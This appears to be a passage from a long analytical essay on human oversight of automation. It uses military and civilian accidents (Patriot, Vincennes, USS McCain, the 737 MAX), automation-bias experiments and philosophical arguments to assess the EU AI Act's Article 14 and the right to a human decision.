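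After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare to fire, but because the system was in automatic mode, making a launcher ready caused it to fire. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor struck the aircraft and killed its pilot.

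Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the attack after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The officer may be an example of a moral crumple zone.

### Why a reliable system produced false alarms

Patriot was good at its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas they defended, and very probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights over the same thirty days, and the board thought that a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks was poorly suited to these conditions.

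Even a low error rate can make a large share of alarms false when friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose Patriot had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. In fact, two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

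A crew who had learned that Patriot was highly reliable could easily conclude that any given alarm was probably true. But they needed to know how often alarms were false when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Unreliable transponders made this worse. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the military identification system, which had performed very poorly in many exercises before the war.

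### Hawley on untrained crews

The Army took much of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything approaching was a target. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft that may be friendly. The automatic mode's rules were "brittle", meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and the Army at first told crews not to use it.

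In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the Patriot air defense system against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. The Army came home confident in the system, then assigned less experienced people to operate it and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this. After the 2003 accidents, a senior specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything.

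US rules required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley says that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that in the hands of an inadequately trained crew, an automated system becomes "a de facto fully automated system", because the crew may be able to intervene but doesn't know when it should.

In the Tornado case, the Ministry of Defence described the Patriot crew as fully trained, but their training had covered general threats and not how to recognise a false alarm. They had formal authority to hold fire, but their training gave them no good reason to use it. The case shows the practical importance of the Delft tracing condition, which requires someone who understands what the system can do.

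But an inadequately trained crew can also do worse than the machine would have done alone. Fogarty thought the data on *Vincennes* might have saved the airliner if it had reached the captain without the crew's intervention. Hawley's account presents him as right and the Army as wrong, so it helps that the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry independently criticised how Patriot crews had learned to trust the system.

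Hawley thinks automation is necessary against a large salvo of missiles, but he wants crews to accept that the system makes mistakes, practise on difficult cases and learn from experience when to trust it. He also wants developers to test prototypes with skilled operators early, because it is usually too late to change much by the time of the formal tests. In 2017 he wrote that crews still made mistakes like those of 2003 when tests of new Patriot software departed from the script.

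### The *John S. McCain*

The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was approaching Singapore before dawn on 21 August 2017, in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Its captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and control the ship's speed at the same time, and ordered a second sailor at the next console to take over the throttles. While transferring the throttles on touchscreens, the sailors also transferred the steering without noticing.

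The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to stay on course. When steering control moved to the console beside him, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to turn left. He reported that he had lost steering, but it was working the whole time from the other console.

The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The sailors had not linked the throttles for the two propellers, so the sailor operating them slowed only the left propeller, which turned the ship further left. The crew regained control about three minutes after the helmsman reported losing it, too late to avoid colliding with a tanker, and ten sailors died.

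The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the Navy above all, because its poor oversight led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It also criticised the use of a backup manual mode, which let one console take over steering from another without the other's agreement. ProPublica reported in 2019 that the captain preferred this mode because he distrusted the computer assistance in the normal one. The Navy's own investigators found that several sailors on the bridge were temporarily assigned from another ship with a different steering system. The Navy later decided to bring back physical throttles.

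The crew of the *McCain* misunderstood which mode the system was in and which console had control, but they were not deferring to a computer. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" made much the same mistake, though in his case the system then selected a target automatically.

### A reactor and an airliner

The distinction between trusting a machine and misunderstanding it also applies outside the armed forces. At Three Mile Island, the operators shut off pumps that had correctly started automatically. The water gauge misled them, and so did a light showing that the control system had signaled a valve to close. They thought the light meant that the valve had closed, but the valve stayed open for more than two hours, so lack of time can't explain the mistake.

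Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down whenever a sensor showed the nose too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. The sensor's readings were wrong on both flights. The pilots fought the software until the aircraft crashed. The first crew had never heard of it, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, but several warnings went off at once. In this case the manufacturer trusted the automation too much and expected too much of the pilots who had to correct it.

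### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in a short paper called "Ironies of Automation" why supervising a machine is so hard. She wrote mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, she argued, but they still expect a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Several ironies follow:

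- Designers make mistakes too, and the operator has to cope with them.
- The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an odd collection of difficult tasks.
- People lose skills that they seldom use. But an operator takes over only when something unusual has happened, and then needs more skill than before.
- Even a motivated person can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.
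- If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster and can weigh more information, a person can't check each decision as it happens.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training. After 1991, the U.S. Army instead reduced training for its Patriot missile crews.

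Bainbridge's point about lost skill applies only partly to Patriot. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's choice of what to practise seems as much to blame as the automation. Many of the sailors on the *McCain* had never properly learned the system.

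The evidence that lapses in vigilance caused these accidents is weaker still. After the 2003 accidents, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". It was a good question, but the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado noticed the track and reacted quickly, and the *Vincennes* crew were overloaded. Uber's test driver in Tempe, who was watching a video, is a much better example of lost vigilance.

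Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka and two colleagues demonstrated it in a 1999 experiment with simulated flying tasks. Participants with a usually reliable automated aid missed problems that it did not flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice when their instruments contradicted it. The Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado had almost no contrary evidence, since the transponder was silent and their communications were poor. "Over-trust" describes their case better than "automation bias", because the Army had taught them not to look for contrary evidence.

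### Sorting the accidents

Several mechanisms were usually at work at once:

| Accident | Over-trust in the machine | Loss of vigilance | Poor or lost skill | Mode confusion | Bad interface | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Not by the crew that fired | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, under 4 minutes |
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes | No clear sign | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, about 1 minute |
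| F/A-18, 2003 | Partly | No clear sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *John S. McCain*, 2017 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, about 3 minutes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | In instruments, not in the automatic pumps | No | Yes | No | Yes | Not mainly |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | By the manufacturer, not the pilots | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case of operators trusting a machine too much. The F/A-18 shootdown is mixed, because the crews believed a missile was coming when there was none, but their commanders had already lost some trust in Patriot and put the launchers on standby. The *McCain* collision shows no over-trust. In the decisions that brought down Iran Air 655, the only signs of it are the silence of the captain of *Sides* and the confidence of the regional commander. The crew of *Vincennes* would probably have done better to trust Aegis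 more.

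## Whether the accidents count against human-oversight laws

The crews of *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries were supervising their machines when they shot down a civilian airliner and friendly jets. If trained crews can't do this job, it seems unwise for European law to rely on human supervisors to make AI safe enough for hospitals, banks and welfare offices. But an office is very different from a missile battery, and the best evidence about civilian oversight, much of it also discouraging, comes from civilian work.

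### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in education, hiring, credit scoring, public administration and medicine. It mostly addresses providers, the companies that develop a system, while the Act calls the organisations that use it deployers. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which has five paragraphs:

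- *Paragraph 1.* Providers must design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.
- *Paragraph 2.* Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including the risks of foreseeable misuse.
- *Paragraph 3.* The measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. Providers can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
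- *Paragraph 4.* The provider must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe halt.
- *Paragraph 5.* Nobody may act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a street camera, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate.

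Another article of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The clause on automation bias is weak because an overseer who remains aware that people tend to follow computers may still follow the one they oversee. Studies have found that the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the machine.

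The two-person check could be stronger if the two people judge independently. Suppose one reviewer accepts 30 per cent of false matches. If a second, equally careless reviewer judges independently, only 9 per cent will get past both, but if the second mostly follows the first, the figure could stay near 30 per cent. The Act says "separately", but Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets both reviewers come from the same organisation and lets one of them be the system's operator. The possible exemptions also cover some of the fields where a false match can do most harm.

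The Act does not cover AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to a Patriot battery. Article 14 doesn't yet bind civilian providers either. The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

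Regulators have little experience of enforcing Article 14. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline that goes through it paragraph by paragraph, but this is national guidance, and the Commission's website has only a short summary that is not legally binding. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The choice matters because a company could pass a checklist by providing a stop button and a paragraph on automation bias in the manual.

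### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people, because overseers are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. He also thinks the policies do harm by reassuring the public about algorithms that governments shouldn't use.

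His evidence comes from ordinary public services. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, regularly overrode programs that advised releasing defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations, which lawmakers often require, can make people trust wrong advice more.

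Green's example of misplaced reassurance is a 2016 Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green argues that there is no reason to use a program that may never change a sentence, and that if it may, the judge's discretion doesn't make its predictions any better.

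Human oversight can also shift blame downwards. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green thinks the chief and the vendors bore more responsibility, because they had chosen to put the software into use.

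He would replace blanket oversight rules with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would publish a report showing that the algorithm is reliable and suits the task. If the agency planned to have people oversee the algorithm, the report would need experimental evidence that they could do so. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

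Under Green's defaults, people should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of individual judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is good, the algorithm should make most of the decision, since too much human involvement may make the results worse. In other cases people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm helps them.

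This is a better way to decide whether to adopt a system than requiring a human to approve its output. But a council vote doesn't help a claimant whose own record contains a mistake, so she still needs someone who can look at her case. Green accepts this up to a point, since he would keep human oversight where the evidence supports it. One of his own sources provides such evidence. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their program's errors. They probably did better than the police in London because they also had the details of the report.

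### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues blame poor oversight laws on a habit of thought they call the "MABA-MABA trap", short for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The idea goes back to 1951, when Paul Fitts made a list for air traffic control of what machines do better, such as routine tasks, and what people do better, such as improvising. A lawmaker who thinks this way adds a person to a program and expects to get the strengths of both.

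A person and a program working together may have the weaknesses of both rather than the strengths. The person can slow the program down or add her own prejudices, and the program can rush her into worse decisions than she would have made alone. Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the person and the program as one system and to state what the person is supposed to do. They use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to do this. Article 14 of the final Act covers the interface and the overseers' understanding, but it leaves open which risks a person is meant to reduce and how.

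### Patriot and Aegis beside Tesla, Airbus and Boeing

Most of the evidence in this debate linking military accidents to civilian AI comes from people who want better oversight, and few of them argue for abolishing it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces over-reliance on machines to three sources.

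- *The user.* Shortly before the first fatal Autopilot crash in the United States, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, praised the system after a test drive and admitted that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.
- *The design.* Airbus software stops pilots from exceeding certain limits, whereas Boeing's normally warns them and lets them insist. Both approaches have good safety records when the company follows them consistently. Boeing departed from its own with the 737 MAX.
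- *The organisation.* The US Army and Navy have similar air-defence systems but use them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On Navy ships with Aegis, several sailors could identify an aircraft by hand even when the system was able to do it.

The US Navy preferred human judgement, but one of its crews still shot down Iran Air 655. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that told crews to assume an aircraft was hostile if it sent no valid identification and time was short. Putting people in charge doesn't help much if they are told to assume the worst.

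Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop can't prevent every accident, and recommend qualification standards for users, consistent design and regular reviews of an organisation's policies. Their comparison of the Army and the Navy is useful, but it covers too few accidents to show how much each policy contributed.

Crootof and colleagues use the *McCain* collision to show how organisations blame the person nearest to an accident. The Navy charged the ship's captain with homicide, though it later dropped the charge, and committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system for its destroyers. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* (2017) instead applied civilian examples to the military, comparing Patriot with Tesla cars and Airbus jets to warn the Pentagon about its own plans for AI. Green doesn't rely on the military accidents. He mentions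 weapons in a footnote, where he notes that there is no agreed definition of "meaningful human control" either.

### From a missile battery to a benefits office

Kahn and colleagues exclude time pressure, workload and stress from their study. These are the main differences between a missile battery and a benefits office, so they matter a great deal when applying the military lessons to Article 14.

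A caseworker may have a week to make a decision, while a missile crew has a minute. She also gets more practice, since she may see dozens of claims a day and real attacks are rare. She can learn which kinds of claim the program gets wrong, provided someone tells her how the cases turned out. The stop button in Article 14 also suits an office better, because applications can wait if a bank switches off its scoring program, but people may die if a crew switches off its missile battery during an attack.

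So a crew's failure to correct a machine in one minute is poor evidence that a caseworker can't do so in a week. Some of the same causes could still arise in an office. Managers can create time pressure by giving each caseworker too many files, and they can teach staff to trust the software as the Army taught Patriot crews to trust theirs.

The British Post Office made a similar mistake without any AI. Kahn and colleagues report that faulty accounting software led to 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, being wrongly prosecuted for embezzlement. Nobody had to decide in seconds, and there was plenty of evidence that the software was wrong, but the people who relied on it found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. Extra time helps only if the people reviewing a computer's output are willing to doubt it and have the authority to act on their doubts.

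The accidents also support some of what Article 14 requires. Poor displays, misunderstood settings and training that discouraged doubt all contributed to them, and a civilian product with the same faults would probably break the Article's rules on interfaces, understanding and automation bias. The accidents show the danger of oversight that is mostly nominal, but they are weak evidence of what happens when an organisation takes those requirements seriously.

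### Experiments with doctors

Experiments in medicine come closer to the decisions that Article 14 covers. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time, those with moderate experience 25 per cent and the most experienced 45 per cent.

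Real products should be wrong less often than that, so the experiment shows how strongly wrong advice influences experts but can't show how often it would mislead them in practice. It is still evidence against the idea that oversight fails only in an emergency.

Training may not solve the problem. In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues reported a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with at least 20 hours of AI training. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, and the others about 85 per cent. The trial was small, but the doctors had about twelve minutes per case, far more time than any Patriot crew had.

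A little knowledge of AI might even make overreliance worse. In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it, those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew a lot. If the same holds for welfare staff, a one-hour course to satisfy Article 14 could do more harm than good.

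Other results are more encouraging. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary or AI-supported breast screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Results published in 2025 showed that AI-supported screening detected 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading by radiologists. In 2026 the researchers reported that cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group, at 1.55 per thousand women against 1.76 in the other.

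The trial shows that doctors and software can work well together on a carefully designed routine task. It doesn't show how much the doctors' review contributed, because the trial had no group in which the software worked alone.

### When a reviewer makes decisions more accurate

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, as most oversight does. Combining the two improved the result when people were better than the AI, but usually made it worse when the AI was better.

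Simple accounting explains much of this pattern. Take a program that makes yes-or-no decisions, and let

- e be the share of its decisions that are wrong,
- c be the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and
- s be the share of right decisions that she spoils by overturning them.

Review then changes the share of correct decisions by

e · c − (1 − e) · s.

If the program is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes, she raises accuracy by one percentage point. She cancels that gain if she also overturns slightly more than 1 per cent of the right decisions. If the program is wrong half the time, the same reviewer raises accuracy by 25 points and can wrongly overturn many more decisions before cancelling the gain.

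Human review therefore improves accuracy most when the program is bad. This partly supports Green, who thinks an agency should fix or stop using a program that bad. But the formula counts every mistake as equally serious. A reviewer who makes a good program slightly less accurate overall might still be worth having if she prevents the mistakes that ruin people, such as false accusations of fraud.

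MIDAS, a program used by Michigan's unemployment agency, looked for fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that claimants often didn't check. If they didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues, citing an Associated Press report, say an audit showed that 93 per cent of these findings were wrong. When a human had reviewed the case, 44 per cent were wrong. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

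The comparison wasn't an experiment, so it doesn't show that human review halved the error rate. Suppose the two groups of cases had been alike at first, with 93 of every 100 accusations false. For only 44 per cent to be false after review, the reviewers would have had to keep all 7 true accusations and throw out about 87 of the false ones. Hardly any reviewers in the experiments did so well, so the cases that people handled were probably stronger to begin with.

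Even so, the Michigan figures count in favour of requiring human review, because almost any reviewer would have improved on a program that was wrong nine times out of ten. But a review requirement guarantees little. The agency's fraud accusations were still wrong 44 per cent of the time with human review, which is too often for it to be taking money from people's wages.

### What the reviewer is allowed to do

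A reviewer can correct more mistakes if she can do more than accept or reject the program's answer. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe the options with a model from computer science, in which a machine can pause and put a question to an outside source, in this case a person. If x is the case and g(x) is what the machine has worked out about it, the arrangements are:

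- *Trivial monitoring.* The result is either g(x) or nothing, because the person can only let the machine finish or stop it.
- *Endpoint action.* The result is f(g(x)), where f is the person's judgement. The machine prepares the case and she decides it.
- *Involved interaction.* The machine and the person pass the case back and forth, and nobody fixes the number of exchanges in advance.

A caseworker who can only discard a fraud score is doing trivial monitoring. If she receives the evidence and decides for herself, that is endpoint action. If she can also correct a wrong address, rerun the program and question the new result, that is involved interaction. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction gives people the best chance of noticing problems, but they warn of a trade-off between explaining what such a system did and deciding who is legally responsible for it.

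They also criticise Article 14 of the EU AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR for not taking account of these differences. The criticism seems fair. Article 14 goes beyond trivial monitoring by requiring that overseers be able to override a system as well as stop it, but only where this is "appropriate and proportionate". An override button is also of little use to someone who hasn't seen the evidence.

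Regulators could find out whether oversight works by copying Dratsch's experiment. A company would mix some wrong outputs into its reviewers' normal workload, then count how many they caught and how many right outputs they overturned. That would give rough values for c and s, and a company that gave its reviewers only a manual and a stop button would find the test hard to pass. The test would also fit Green's proposal that agencies should prove oversight works before relying on it.

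### The nine roles

The strongest defence of oversight laws is that accuracy isn't their only purpose. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop can play, and one person may play several of them. The accidents bear on some of these roles much more than on others:

| Role | What the person is there to do | Do the accidents bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, or adjust a decision to an individual case | Yes. A Patriot crew accepted a false missile track. |
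| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Yes. The 737 MAX pilots could not regain control. |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Hardly |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | No |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Partly. An Army board recommended reprimanding an officer for a failure that his training had encouraged. |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Yes. "Positive human control" of Patriot could mean just having someone at the console. |
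| Friction | Slow the system down | Partly. Commanders put the Patriot launchers on standby, but one misunderstood order was enough to fire. |
| Warm body | Keep a human in a job | No |
| Interface | Pass information between the system and other people | Yes. A petty officer on *Vincennes* called out the wrong altitude. |

The accidents count most against laws that expect a person to correct a machine or take over from it at short notice. They give little reason to doubt that a claimant should be able to ask a person to explain a decision. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people thought legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved, though they cared much more about how the data had been gathered. Having a person explain a decision may therefore make it easier to accept without making it more accurate.

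This defence has limits. A caseworker who hasn't read the file can't give the real reasons for a decision and may invent some. If she can't change the decision, holding her accountable makes her a moral crumple zone. So she needs information and authority for these roles too, though she needn't be as fast or vigilant as a missile crew. The warm-body role is an odd reason for a safety law because it protects the worker, and patients or claimants may be harmed if she makes more mistakes than the machine.

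Only part of this defence applies to Article 14. The article's stated purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which mostly means correcting errors and dealing with failures. The accidents and the experiments are most discouraging about people's ability to do these tasks. Fundamental rights in EU law include dignity and fair treatment, so a government could also keep a caseworker so that claimants have someone to question. It should then give the caseworker the file and the power to change the decision, and it shouldn't treat her signature as proof that the program was right.

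## Dignity, the right to a human decision and bans

If a welfare office keeps a caseworker out of respect for claimants, the arrival of a more accurate program is no reason to replace her. Some philosophers and campaigners go further and argue that people should never hand the gravest decisions to a machine, even one that would decide better than they do. This claim became well known as an argument against autonomous weapons, and people now make it about courts and hospitals too.

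### Asaro and Heyns on killing by machine

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, co-founded the same arms-control committee as Sparrow. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argues that engineers can test whether a machine distinguishes soldiers from civilians well enough, but not whether it ought to decide whom to kill. He thinks it ought not to, "even if measurably better than human performance", and that a person must make an informed decision about the lives at stake in each use of lethal force.

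Asaro's argument is mainly about what the laws of war require of soldiers. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A villager who shoots at soldiers to stop them from murdering his family doesn't meet the last condition, so anyone deciding whether to target him has to understand why he is shooting. Asaro concludes that the law requires soldiers to deliberate, and that a program which produced the right answers would still not have deliberated.

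If a machine were better at telling soldiers from civilians, Asaro would have it advise a human, who would then decide. This is a good answer when there is time to think. But in the experiments on human review, people who overruled a more accurate adviser often made the result worse. Asaro's principle could therefore lead to more civilian deaths, which would give the potential victims a reason to object to it.

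Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, reached a similar view in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He accepted that robots might save lives on average, since they don't panic or take revenge. But he argued that if it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, no level of performance can justify it. A person has to make the decision and bear the moral burden of each death. Otherwise nobody has weighed the victim's life, and he has been disposed of like an object. Heyns borrowed Sparrow's comparison with exterminating vermin and wrote of "mechanized pesticide".

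Heyns also thought that soldiers sometimes do better than the law requires. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, once had an Austrian officer in his sights. The Austrian lit a cigarette, and Lussu found he couldn't shoot a man who was smoking. The law allowed him to fire, and a robot built only to meet the legal minimum would have done so.

One difficulty is that other weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner may never see the people his shells hit. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter so much whether a soldier is killed by a machine or a human. Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity, but that other weapons and technologies can too, and she advises campaigners not to rely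 on dignity alone. Heyns could reply that somebody decided to fire the shell. But somebody also decides to launch an autonomous weapon, so the difference is how much that person knows about whom it will kill.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered a different explanation in 2015. They doubted that anyone could express moral judgement as a list of rules for a machine to follow. They also argued that even a machine that always chose correctly would do something wrong, because it could not act for the right reasons.

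The main example Purves and his colleagues use is a sociopath who joins the army because he likes following orders. He fights in a just war, kills only enemy soldiers and uses no more force than he should, but their suffering means nothing to him. Purves and his colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about sending him to war, and think readers should feel the same about sending a machine.

They saw that this argument might also condemn driverless cars, which most people welcome. A car that can't avoid a crash may have to choose between hitting a pedestrian and endangering its passenger, and it doesn't care about either. They answer that the reason against letting a machine make such choices is strong but can be outweighed. Self-driving cars would save lives mainly by avoiding practical mistakes, such as braking too late, and would seldom have to choose between lives. The same reasoning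 would permit an autonomous weapon that was much better than soldiers at avoiding wrongful deaths, so these philosophers oppose autonomous weapons less absolutely than Asaro does.

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, thinks Purves and his colleagues have not found an objection that applies only to weapons, because self-driving cars sometimes make life-and-death decisions too. He also points out that just war theory traditionally requires the right intention for going to war, which is a matter for politicians, and that Purves and his colleagues had to extend this requirement to every act on the battlefield.

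They also accept a more awkward consequence about landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. A smarter mine that spared children would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons, so it would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to the ordinary mine. They say the lives it saved could outweigh this objection. That must be right, but it suggests that the machine's lack of reasons matters much less than what it does.

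The conclusion for road vehicles may be the reverse of Asaro's. A submission from Monash University, where Sparrow works, to an Australian transport regulator argues that human drivers would be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots" once driverless vehicles are safer for other people, and that the law should then forbid humans to drive.

### Courts, hospitals and "digital dehumanisation"

Asaro suggested that reasoning similar to his argument about weapons might apply when officials automate decisions about detention, deportation, eviction or health care. In his view, due process is the right to question a rule, and whether it fits one's case, before people who can understand the question. He therefore thinks no automated judge could ever be good enough to replace a human one.

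The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2017) draws almost the opposite conclusion from the rule of law. Because laws are general rules and a program can apply rules without a judge's biases, he thinks governments should automate the administration and enforcement of law as far as they can. This is persuasive for a parking fine but less so where the parties disagree about what a rule means, because whoever settles that question is partly making the law.

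In 2019 two American law professors, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, gave another reason to keep human judges. They argued that in a democracy the people who judge should be subject to judgment themselves. A judge can imagine being tried and might be one day, which is not true of a program, however accurate it is. Heyns had made a similar point about weapons when he wrote that machines lack both morality and mortality. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that AI may support judges but should not replace them.

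In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which states that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The recommendation isn't binding, and this sentence is too broad if read literally. An implanted defibrillator decides within seconds whether to shock a patient's heart, and nobody wants it to wait for a doctor. It acts for the patient, who agreed to the implant, whereas a weapon acts against its target. Using AI to allocate scarce ventilators lies somewhere between, since helping one patient means refusing another.

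Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has also widened its subject to include policing, border control and welfare. It uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for reducing people to data and using that data to make decisions that harm them. The comparison with weapons is useful when software stops a family's benefits and nobody will listen to them. But every large welfare system reduces people to data, even one that uses paper forms. A wrongly refused claimant can also usually appeal, unlike a soldier who has been killed.

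### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

In "A Right to a Human Decision", published in 2020, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined four possible grounds for such a right:

- people might decide more accurately;
- the person concerned might have a better chance to take part and hear the reasons;
- a human might give the case more individual attention;
- machine decisions might harm people outside the case.

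He concluded that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision. Human officials are often inaccurate, and they may not listen or explain their decisions. He instead proposed a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

In statistics, a program is calibrated if its probabilities are right on average. Of all the defendants to whom it gives a 20 per cent chance of missing court, about 20 per cent should miss it:

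P(misses court | score = s) = s.

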